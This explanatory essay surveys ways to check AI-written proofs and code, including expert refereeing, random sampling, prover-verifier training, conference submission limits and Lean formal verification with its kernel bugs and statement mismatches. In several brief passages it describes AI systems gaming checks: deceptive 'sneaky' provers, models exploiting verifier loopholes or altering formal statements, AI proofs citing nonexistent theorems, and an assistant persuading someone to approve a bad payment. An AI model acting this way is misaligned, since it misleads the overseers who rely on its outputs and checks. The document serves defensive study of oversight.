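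People need to read AI output even when its developer is confident in it. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in the first round of the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of such work is hard to establish without experts. After experts had commented, the company thought at least five attempts were probably right. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one attempt the company had been confident about was wrong, even though the process had included exchanges with ChatGPT to verify the arguments.

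### How First Proof refereed AI proofs

For the second round, in June 2026, First Proof set up a process much like a journal's. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe how it worked:

1. Mathematicians supplied ten problems they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages.
2. The organisers ran four AI systems on the problems themselves. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.
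3. They gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, to hide which system had written them.
4. Thirty experts met at Harvard for two days, and two or three of them refereed each solution. They gave most weight to correctness, and also commented on novelty, writing and citations.
5. The editors read the reports and gave each solution one verdict.

One system failed to answer one problem for technical reasons, which left 39 solutions.

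| Verdict | What it meant | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only matters of style remained | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Any errors were easy to correct, or the mathematics was right but the citations or writing were poor | 12 |
| Major revisions | The strategy might work, but a flaw needed significant work | 3 |
| Rejected | The strategy was not clearly salvageable | 19 |

Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to ask whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix an error without further review. Someone checking AI-written code or analysis can ask the same question to decide whether to repair a draft or start again.

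Seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one system, the result that Tao described to the International Congress of Mathematicians. But only 17 of the 39 solutions passed, so one picked at random would probably have failed. A reader could quickly set aside at least five of the 19 rejected solutions, which were presented as incomplete, but the others took more work to check.

The solutions tended to prove routine steps in great detail and hurry over the hardest one. One solution relied on a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. That paper contained no such theorem. Another solution cited a result as true everywhere when it was true only "almost everywhere", a technical phrase that allows exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have struggled to find that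 error. Someone short of time should therefore find the step on which the whole proof depends, and look up any source it cites, before reading the routine calculations.

Even correct proofs could be hard to check. One referee called a solution essentially flawless but found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its technical arguments were so tangled and unmotivated. Three systems solved a geometry problem by closely following a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two of them reused the paper's labels but did not cite it. A citation would have let readers compare the system's argument directly with Schwartz's.

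If all 30 experts worked both days, they spent about 60 person-days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half per solution. OpenAI's system produced its ten solutions for $117, about $12 each. Five passed, the same number as for a system that cost $4,799.

The third round, in October, gave negative scores to wrong answers, so a system could do better by giving no answer. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system solved nine problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven. AI proofs had become more reliable, but many were still unpleasant to check. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and a third of the best system's solutions received negative average scores for their writing.

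### Checking a random sample

Refereeing all 722 manuscripts at a day and a half each would take about 1,100 working days. It would probably take longer, because First Proof limited solutions to 12 pages. A quicker approach is to check a random sample.

Suppose a share p of the outputs contain a serious error. The chance that n outputs chosen at random are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 3/n, that chance is about 5%. So if all n are correct, you can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. (The approximation is slightly too cautious for small samples, so the table gives exact figures.)

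| Outputs checked and found correct | Upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% limit therefore takes about 300 full checks. For a fixed collection of 722 papers, 225 would be enough, because each check leaves fewer papers unchecked. Those 225 checks would still take about 340 working days at First Proof's rate. One faulty output in the sample of 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

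These figures assume that the checkers never miss a serious error. If they catch only 70% of faulty outputs, the limit becomes 3/(0.7n), or 1.4% for 300 clean checks. The checkers must also not choose which outputs they check, since people tend to pick short or famous ones. If some results have formal proofs, it makes sense to draw the sample from the rest.

Small samples are most useful for rejecting bad batches. If a fifth of a batch is faulty, a reviewer who checks ten outputs at random will find at least one faulty output 89% of the time. A team that receives 500 AI-written reports can check ten of them before deciding whether the rest are worth reading.

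#### When outputs depend on each other

The 3/n rule puts an upper bound on the share of outputs that contain an error of their own, but a paper with no error of its own can still rely on a paper that has one. Suppose 60 of 100 papers rely on one other paper in the collection, which is the only one with an error. Checking 30 papers at random will miss that error 70% of the time. The checker will then correctly conclude that fewer than one paper in ten contains an error, although 61 of the 100 theorems have no valid proof.

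One 62-page manuscript in the OpenAI release relies on two other new manuscripts from the same release for its proof. It concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given equation has a solution in fractions. Of the three withdrawn manuscripts, two failed because of an error in the third. Checkers should therefore map which outputs rely on which, and start with the ones that support the most others. They should count a sampled paper as correct only if they have also checked everything in the release that it relies on.

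Dependence also makes it risky to apply the limit to future outputs. If a model has learned something false about a technique, all its papers that use that technique will be wrong. A clean sample from October's papers is weak evidence about November's if November's problems call for that technique.

#### When one error is too many

Suppose a company checks a random 300 of 10,000 AI-written code changes, finds no faults, and accepts all 10,000. The 1% limit still allows about 100 faulty changes. The company may reasonably accept that if the worst any of them could do is misalign a button. But a low error rate isn't enough if one of them exposes every customer's password, and the sample had a 97% chance of missing that change.

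A larger sample doesn't solve this, because to show that fewer than one change in a million is faulty, the company would need to check about three million changes and find no faults. It would do better to sort changes by how much harm they could do, check every change to the login system, and sample the rest. An attacker who knows this will try to hide harmful code in a change that looks minor, so the sorting should be based on what a change can affect rather than how its author describes it.

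### Training models to write solutions people can check

People can check more output if each piece is easier to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions to school mathematics problems harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging these solutions as when judging solutions from a model with less of this training.

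Their remedy was to train a model to convince a much weaker one:

1. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions to problems with known answers. It plays two roles. The "helpful" prover tries to be right, and the "sneaky" prover tries to write wrong solutions that look right.
2. The researchers train a small model, the verifier, to predict whether each solution is correct.
3. They reward the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that it finds convincing.
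4. They train the verifier on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it, and repeat the process.

The small verifier can't easily solve the problems itself, so the helpful prover has to lay out its reasoning clearly. The sneaky prover's wrong solutions soon have confident wording and tidy formatting too, so the verifier can't rely on either. As training went on, people with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

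The helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much from training as that of a model rewarded purely for right answers. A more readable but less accurate model can still be the better choice if readers catch more of its mistakes. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and readers catch 40% of its wrong answers, while a more readable model is right 85% of the time and readers catch 80%. If readers accept every right answer, 6.3% of the answers they accept from the first model are wrong, compared with 3.4% from the second.

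The method needs problems with known answers, which open research problems don't have, and school exercises are much shorter than research papers. A model trained this way might also write clearly only in the style that suited its verifier. The advisory group's approach avoids the loss of accuracy by having one model find the proof first, and then having the same model or another rewrite it with a proper introduction, precise statements and credit for earlier ideas. The rewriting can introduce new errors, so people should check the version they will rely on. The group also encouraged companies to release the original output, so readers can see whether the rewriting introduced an odd step.

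### Rules that ration checking

If people still can't keep up, someone has to decide which work gets checked. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced experimental rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the new rules, nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

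The video resembles Tao's proposal that authors should be able to give an expert-level talk on anything they publish. Making it takes an honest author an hour or two, and it becomes awkward to submit a proof that nobody on the team has followed. But a presenter can read out an explanation that a model wrote. A short live conversation about the hardest step would be harder to fake, though it would also take reviewers' time.

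Other organisations have protected their reviewers in different ways:

| Organisation | Rule | Who does less checking |
|---|---|---|
| The US National Institutes of Health | Since September 2025, a researcher can lead at most six grant applications a year | Grant reviewers |
| arXiv's computer science section | Since October 2025, it has taken review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them | arXiv's volunteer moderators |
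| curl, a widely used program for transferring data | In January 2026, it stopped paying for reports of security bugs, after receiving many worthless ones | The program's maintainers |

arXiv's rule moves the checking to journals and conferences, which have too few reviewers themselves. curl's rule reduces the reward for sending in a report that might be wrong, but it also stops paying people who find real bugs. Someone who wants to use an AI critic on curl can still do so. They just have to care about the result for some reason other than the money.

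Hiring committees can also reduce the reward for producing more papers. According to Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026), a group of theory faculty urged committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well candidates understand them. If committees did this, a fourth paper from that period would do little for a candidate's career. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which followed a meeting of 32 mathematicians, says that academic incentives must change as the relative value of different kinds of work shifts. It also warns that many of its proposed changes may give faculty more work for a while.

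### The case against limits

STOC limits each author to five submissions, but the total can still grow. The previous two editions drew about 800 submissions each, and by November 2026 the public list for 2027 had 1,665. The limit may have prevented a larger increase, but reviewers still face about twice as many papers. People who had never submitted to STOC can now write a plausible paper with AI, and the limit doesn't affect them if they submit only one.

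Submission limits also count papers, even though the scarce resource is reviewers' time. A five-page proof in a familiar style counts the same toward an author's limit as a 199-page proof. An author with six short results may combine them into one long paper that is harder to review than six separate ones. A professor who works closely with eight students may have to choose which of them can submit, even if every paper is sound.

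Delay also does harm. If one author had submitted OpenAI's 722 manuscripts under STOC's rule, it would have taken 145 conferences. Most of the correct results would have stayed unpublished while other researchers spent years on the same problems. But OpenAI did not need a conference to release its manuscripts, and anyone else can also post work on a website. Limits at conferences and journals may therefore move unchecked work elsewhere more than they reduce it.

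The best reply is that posting a result is different from asking referees to review it. Anyone can post 722 manuscripts with a clear note saying which ones nobody has checked. It is harder to justify asking volunteers to spend 1,100 days on them when each took a few hours to produce. Klowden and Tao's rule supports limiting such requests, and it suggests basing the limits on how hard the work is to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project on open problems chooses tasks on this basis, including only those where a program can verify a proposed solution. A conference could set a higher limit for papers with a formal proof, since referees would have less to check.

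Sampling is another alternative to a fixed limit. A conference could let authors submit as many papers as they like, referee two of each author's papers at random, and return the whole batch if either has a serious error. An author whose papers are wrong a fifth of the time would have the batch returned 36% of the time, and so would have a strong reason to check the papers first. The rule would be harsh on a careful author who made one honest mistake in ten papers, who would have a one in five chance of losing the nine good ones too. Letting that author withdraw the faulty paper and pay for a second sample would soften the penalty but favour authors with money.

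## Checking AI output with a formal verifier

Checking a random sample leaves most proofs unread and some errors in place, whereas a formal verifier can check every step of every proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and gave Claude most of the credit. The proof was very long and strange, as Singal (2026) describes in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, but Alpöge released Lean code with it so that others could check it.

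Someone who runs that code doesn't have to follow the proof or trust Claude. The proof is a certificate, like the two prime factors of 8051. The person only has to trust the program that checks it and understand the claim being proved.

### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean has a formal statement and a proof. This is a complete example:

```
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := ⟨n, by omega⟩
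```

The part before `:=` is the formal statement that for every natural number n, there is a number k such that n + n = 2k. The part after it is the proof, which sets k to n and uses a tool called omega to show that n + n = 2n. If the proof set k to n + 1 instead, omega would fail and Lean would report an error. The proof covers every natural number, whereas tests could confirm the claim only for a finite set of values, such as the first billion.

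A tactic, such as omega, constructs a detailed proof, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks it against fixed rules. For 2 + 2 = 4, an example in the lecture notes *Introduction to Lean*, the tactic produces only a short proof that refers to a calculation, and the kernel does the calculation itself. If a bug makes a tactic produce a wrong proof, the kernel should reject it.

The same is true of a proof written by AI. People can therefore let an unreliable model try thousands of approaches, because they only need to look at what the kernel accepts. Klowden and Tao estimate that translating a written proof into Lean takes five to ten times as long as writing it. This made the method too slow for most papers until AI could do the translation.

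### Gaps, added assumptions and bugs

Lean lets people write `sorry` in place of a missing proof so they can work on the rest first. It also lets them add axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. Someone who added Fermat's last theorem as an axiom could then "prove" it in one line.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of checks that rule out these shortcuts:

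1. Compile the code and confirm that Lean reports no errors or warnings. In the usual editor, two blue ticks appear beside a proved theorem. The theorem may still rely on an earlier result that someone left unproved.
2. Ask Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem. It should list only three standard ones, or some of them. A gap anywhere in the chain of results appears as `sorryAx`.
3. Run the stored proof through the kernel again, using a separate tool. This catches code that added a theorem without sending it to the kernel.
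4. If the proof might be deceptive, use a tool called Comparator. A trusted person first writes a file containing the statement without a proof. Comparator then confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, with the same definitions and no extra axioms. It can also check the proof with several kernels written by different people.

The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones. This is sensible even if nobody intends to cheat, because a model trained to get proofs accepted may find a loophole in the checker instead of a proof.

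In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that Lean's kernel accepted. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. A week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted the disproof. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) attributes this to two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to check part of one kind of definition. The old nanoda did check that part, but it had a different bug, which a newer version had already fixed.

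A bug in Lean's kernel could have let a malicious program prove any statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release notes for the repaired version, adds that Comparator did not prevent this. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues pushed a fix an hour after someone reported the bug.

An independent checker is therefore useful only if it is up to date. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October, Lean came with four extra kernels, and one command could run them all. They give somewhat less protection than four independent kernels would, because checkers with a common origin, like AI critics, can miss the same errors. One of the four, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel in July because it had copied that part of the design. Of the other three, one is a translation of another.

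Running the checks can also take a powerful computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem is 13 million lines long. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that Anthropic asked its author to look at the code and that the author's computer ran out of memory. The code compiled only after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The author had first put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files.

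### Reading the formal statement

Even if every kernel accepts a proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement is the one people meant. Fermat's last theorem is that if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The Xena Project post gives this attempt to write it in Lean:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement is false, even though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Klowden and Tao point out that an AI could use such an example to produce a formally certified proof that Fermat's last theorem is false. The proof would be valid, but it would refute the faulty Lean statement rather than the theorem. Adding the conditions a > 0 and b > 0 fixes the statement, and c then can't be 0 either. A reader who knows Lean can find this mistake in a minute without reading any of the 13 million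 lines.

A mistake can also make a statement too easy to prove. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* use the fact that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. Suppose the formal version instead assumes that p is prime and that p = 4. Lean will accept a proof that p is odd, because no such p exists, so the claim can never fail. To catch this, a reader can ask for an example that meets all the assumptions, such as p = 3 for the correct version.

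This second mistake is probably more dangerous, because a verified proof of something people already believed would give them little reason to look for an error. A verified "refutation" of Fermat's last theorem would surprise everyone, so people would look for one.

#### How much there is to read

A short statement can depend on long definitions. One result in OpenAI's October release shows that the zeta function, whose zeros are the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros in part of the region where they might have been. According to Leech and colleagues, the result's formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Human experts check Mathlib carefully, so a reader has little to examine beyond those nine lines.

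By contrast, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that were not yet in Mathlib when the Xena Project post appeared. The post also discusses the AI company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list.

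The author thinks the best evidence that those definitions are right is that Axiom managed to prove the theorem. If a wrong definition had left a group off the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false and a proof should be impossible. But if the theorem were only that every finite simple group is on the list, a wrong definition that added an extra group would not make it false, so a person would still have to check that everything on the list belongs there.

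Errors in shared definitions can affect many theorems at once. Klowden and Tao note that someone could in theory corrupt mathematics by subtly changing key definitions in a library like Mathlib. Honest mistakes made in a hurry could have similar effects. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support a large, coordinated effort to translate mathematics into Lean, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

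### The Lean proofs in OpenAI's release

Two figures for the share of OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code seem to disagree, but they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 42% of 372 | 156 |
| Papers with at least some Lean code | 45% of 722 | 325 |

One result can have several papers, and some papers came with Lean code that proves only part of what they claim. The Xena Project post also counts theorems and finds 290 with Lean code. For about 38 of these, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

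Someone therefore has to compare each formal statement with the problem it is supposed to settle. On 10 October, four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed that the statements matched. On 12 November, the Xena Project post reported that still nobody had systematically done the necessary tests, though its author had no reason to expect any to fail.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists the four tests from that post: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Computers can do most of the work for the last three. The first needs someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics, but that person doesn't have to read the proof.

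None of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean catches errors people miss, because the three share a sign error and so count as one case, and more than half of all the papers had no Lean code.

#### When the paper claims more than Lean checked

A later OpenAI release shows why readers should compare the paper and the code claim by claim. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any space with the same topology, or overall shape, as a four-dimensional sphere has the same smooth structure, which determines how calculus works on it.

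The Lean proof shows that one exception exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. But GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers also claim infinitely many exceptions. OpenAI gave two proofs, and only one had a Lean version. Morrison, who had helped develop the mathematics behind the other, joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that without a Lean proof "maybe it is nonsense", and set up a public project to write one.

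A correct theorem can also come with a written proof that Lean has never checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written one. To prove a theorem in Lean, an AI can use any valid argument. Checking the written proof is harder because the AI has to translate each definition and step into Lean without changing its meaning.

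Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, so a specialist may still be able to work out what one short theorem means. If the formal statement is right, a mismatch between the written proof and the Lean proof casts no doubt on the theorem. The mismatch does matter to someone who wants to reuse a lemma from the written proof, because Lean may have checked a different lemma or none at all.

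### The objection to the Connes counterexample

In August 2026, people disagreed about whether one of OpenAI's verified proofs had settled the right question. The proof concerned Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is about groups. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians can use each group to build a von Neumann algebra, an object that keeps only some of the information about the group.

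Two different groups can have the same von Neumann algebra, as do the moves of a clock with four hours and the flips of a pair of light switches. Moving the clock's hand forward by zero, one, two or three hours gives a group with four operations. Flipping neither switch, either one or both gives another. The groups are different because moving the hand forward one hour takes four repetitions to get back to the start, while any combination of flips takes at most two.

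Connes conjectured that a group can't have the same algebra as a different group if it meets two conditions, known as ICC and property (T). A group is ICC if every operation except "do nothing" has infinitely many conjugates, which are the versions of it you get by doing another operation first and undoing that one afterwards. Property (T) is a technical kind of rigidity. OpenAI announced on 1 August that it had found different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra. It published a proof in 37,000 lines of Lean.

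J. L. Nielsen responded the next day. According to 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想*, an article from the Chinese technology site QbitAI, Nielsen argued that one of the groups met neither condition. The steps in the code that dealt with ICC concerned a transformed version of the group, Nielsen said, and might not cover some elements of the original. The article gives three possible explanations:

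- The code's definition of property (T) is wrong.
- The proof covers only part of the group.
- The group in the code is not the one in OpenAI's written explanation.

If the formal theorem is that two different groups exist, both meet the conditions, and both have the same algebra, then the conjecture could still be true only if the verifier's kernel has a bug. Without a bug, the kernel would reject a proof that covered only part of a group. If a group in the code differs from its written description, the description is wrong, but the groups in the code still refute the conjecture.

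Nielsen also wrote the objections in Lean, and the code compiled without gaps. But those proofs are about the groups as Nielsen defined them, so they refute OpenAI's counterexample only if OpenAI's groups are the same. If someone proved in Lean, using OpenAI's own definitions, that one of the groups was not ICC, Lean would have accepted two contradictory theorems, and the fault would be in its kernel or its logic.

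The best answer to the objection is that two other pairs of groups each disprove the conjecture, even if OpenAI's pair does not. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, constructed one pair with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and gives a conventional written proof that both groups meet the conditions. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, hosted by Anthropic, gives the other pair.

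Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as ICC with property (T). They differ much as the clock and the switches do, because some have elements that take four repetitions to return to the start and one has no such elements. Zhou's account is a specialist's description of the construction and doesn't check the code line by line. The online encyclopedia MathWorld treats OpenAI's infinite family of groups as an established result.

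The objection therefore didn't save the conjecture, although people were still sharing the objection weeks later. On 13 September, Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted Nielsen's summary, which ends "The conjecture remains open." A published comparison of each formal definition with its textbook version would have let readers judge the objection much sooner.

### Settling the statement before the search

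Agreeing on the formal statement before anyone looks for a proof is safer, because a generator then can't make its task easier by changing the statement. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that works this way. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 significant unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Fifty already had formal statements in Formal Conjectures, a public collection run by Google, and Epoch AI had an AI write the other 18.

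Epoch AI published the problems and used Comparator to check the answers. Each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other models solved none. The other 338 attempts ran out of budget without a verified proof, so no expert had to read them. In the second round of First Proof, by contrast, experts had to referee the 19 solutions they rejected.

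The 18 AI-written statements are the weakest part of the test. They are fairly simple and passed a first review, but Epoch AI's staff are not Lean experts and were looking for more reviewers. With more attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems, two of them by disproof. When a conjecture is disproved, its formal statement needs especially careful checking, because leaving out one condition can make a true conjecture false, as happened with Fermat's last theorem.

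Requiring Lean can also be expensive. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The written proof could cite a deep theorem, while the Lean version had to include a proof of that theorem because Mathlib did not have one. A model might therefore find a correct proof, but the budget could run out before the proof is translated into Lean.

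#### Two proofs of the same claim

In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, each with a Lean version, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The claim concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the permanent is ad + bc, while the better-known determinant is ad − bc. The determinant of a large table can be calculated quickly. The proofs establish that the permanent can't be calculated quickly using only additions and multiplications, because the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

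A reader has to check how the code defines a permanent, a method and the number of steps. If the definition of a method accidentally allowed additions but not multiplications, the theorem would be trivially true, since additions alone can't produce a product like ad.

Having two Lean versions of a statement makes such mistakes easier to find, because someone can ask an AI to prove in Lean that the two are equivalent. If it succeeds, and different people wrote the definitions without copying each other, both versions are unlikely to contain the same mistake. If it fails, the step where it gets stuck may show where the definitions differ. Any project that can produce a second translation of its statement can use this method, even if it has only one proof.

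Someone who wants to accept an AI's proof without reading it could combine these practices as follows:

1. Have a person who knows the subject write the formal statement or check it, using definitions from an established library where possible.
2. Prove a few simple facts about any new definition. A definition of "prime", for instance, should include 2 and 3 but not 1 or 4.
3. Give an example that meets all the theorem's assumptions.
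4. Put the statement in a file that the generator can't change, and check the finished proof against it with several up-to-date kernels.
5. Say next to the written result exactly which of its claims Lean has checked.

A person who can't read Lean could have a model translate the formal statement back into ordinary language without showing it the original informal statement. If the translation differs from the original, the difference is worth taking to an expert. A match is weaker evidence, because the model may overlook a condition missing from the formal statement and describe the familiar theorem instead.

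### Proofs about software

De Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that code is correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A program's specification plays the same role as a theorem's formal statement, so a proof that the kernel accepts covers even inputs nobody thought to test.

In a talk, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, described how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used data compression library, from C into Lean in early 2026, passed the library's test suite, and then proved that the code was correct. The AI had no special training in proving theorems.

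Such a proof guarantees only what the specification requires. A specification for a compression program can require that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets that requirement. The specification can't also require every file to get smaller. There are 2ⁿ possible files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would have the same compressed version, and decompression could not recover both. A useful specification might also require the output to follow the standard format, so that other programs can read it. Ordinary tests can show how much space the program saves on typical files.

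A complete proof can still leave out things the user cares about. If the specification covers only the program's output, the program could take a week to produce it or use all the computer's memory. The proof also assumes that the underlying software and hardware work correctly. In April 2026, readers on Hacker News (2026) discussed a memory error in Lean's runtime, code that a compiled Lean program needs in order to run. One pointed out that the error was not in the kernel, so it did not undermine Lean's proof checking. But a fault in the runtime could still affect someone running a verified program.

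#### A verified program that checks proofs

One of Lean's new kernels, con-leche, shows how developers can reduce these risks. Claude wrote it and proved it consistent under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's development. The proof means that con-leche can't accept a proof of a contradiction, assuming the usual rules of set theory are consistent. De Moura says this rules out false proofs caused by programming mistakes in the kernel. The kernel is also fast, checking all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds.

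The compiler and runtime used to build and run con-leche could still have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is very unlikely to appear in Rust's as well, so a proof that passes both versions is more trustworthy than one that passes only one.

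A kernel suits this approach because mathematicians can define a valid proof exactly. Most software is harder to specify. A payroll program has to follow tax laws that leave some cases unclear, and users may want an app to be easy to use without being able to define "easy". As Wentworth argued, writing a complete specification can take as much work as writing the code.

A partial specification can still be worthwhile. A hospital could require a proof that its AI-written records system never shows a patient's file to someone without permission, and review the rest of the system in the usual way. People would have to read the definition of permission carefully, including what happens in an emergency. But they wouldn't have to search every future change for a way around it, because the verifier could recheck the property each time.

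### Proofs about what AI does in the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach from programs to the actions of AI systems, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of an accident in a year.

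Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam, and the specification is that the water must never rise above 100 metres. In the world model, the lake has an area of one square kilometre and rivers bring in at most 500 cubic metres of water a second. The gates take ten minutes to open and can then release 600 cubic metres a second. While they open, the lake can gain at most 300,000 cubic metres, which raises it by 30 centimetres. So a controller meets the specification if it always starts opening the gates by the time the water reaches 99.7 metres and keeps them open while the water is at or above that level. Nobody has to understand how the AI decides what to do at lower levels to check this.

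Now suppose a storm brings in 700 cubic metres a second. Even with the gates fully open, the lake rises by 36 centimetres an hour and soon passes 100 metres. The proof contains no error, but its assumption about the rivers is wrong.

This is the main objection to the proposal. Mathematicians can define a prime number completely, but nobody can list everything that might happen to a dam, such as a sensor freezing or a log blocking a gate. The problem is much worse for an AI assistant that talks to millions of people. Proving that it never causes serious harm would require a definition of harm and a model of how people respond to what they read.

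An inexact world model may still be enough if its assumptions are cautious, but cautious assumptions can rule out every useful design. Engineers could assume inflows of up to 1,000 cubic metres a second, well above anything on record, and allow for a blocked gate. But if 1,000 flows in and the gates release only 600, no controller can keep the water below 100 metres indefinitely. Engineers would learn from the verifier that the dam needs larger gates, which is useful to know before building it but doesn't make an existing dam safe.

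Another reply is to monitor whether the world still matches the model. If the measured inflow exceeds the assumed limit, the system can warn people and switch to a simpler emergency plan. This works if there is enough time and a safe fallback. A dam operator may have hours to evacuate a valley, but an AI that has already given someone dangerous instructions can't take them back.

Supporters can also point out that the proposal makes assumptions easier to review. Hydrologists who can't inspect an AI's billions of parameters can question an inflow limit written on one page. This is an advantage over relying on tests alone. It also fits Klowden and Tao's rule, because it lets AI build a controller that people couldn't otherwise check. However, the advantage shrinks if the world model is as long as the definitions behind the Hodge conjecture, or if another AI wrote it and nobody has compared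 it with the real world.

The proposal is therefore most convincing for machines with a narrow task, measurable surroundings and a safe way to stop, such as a dam, a lift or a warehouse robot that has to keep its distance from people. For a general assistant, developers could still prove limits on the software around it, for example that the assistant can't send money without a person's approval. However, it could persuade someone to approve a bad payment.

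## Work that neither people nor programs can check

People and programs can check parts of some work, but not the overall judgement. Suppose a charity asks an AI whether to spend its endowment over the next ten years or keep most of it for the next fifty. A critic can find a wrong figure in the answer, and a spreadsheet can confirm the sums. But nobody can write a formal statement that settles the question, the trustees disagree about it, and they will have retired before anyone knows the outcome. Long-range forecasts, new concepts and much theoretical research on AI safety have the same problem.

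Read strictly, Klowden and Tao's rule means that nobody should rely on AI for work that neither people nor programs can check. Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, is a difficult case for this rule because AI developers plan to hand much of it to AI, and an unnoticed mistake could lead them to release a dangerous system.

### Leike's case for automating alignment research

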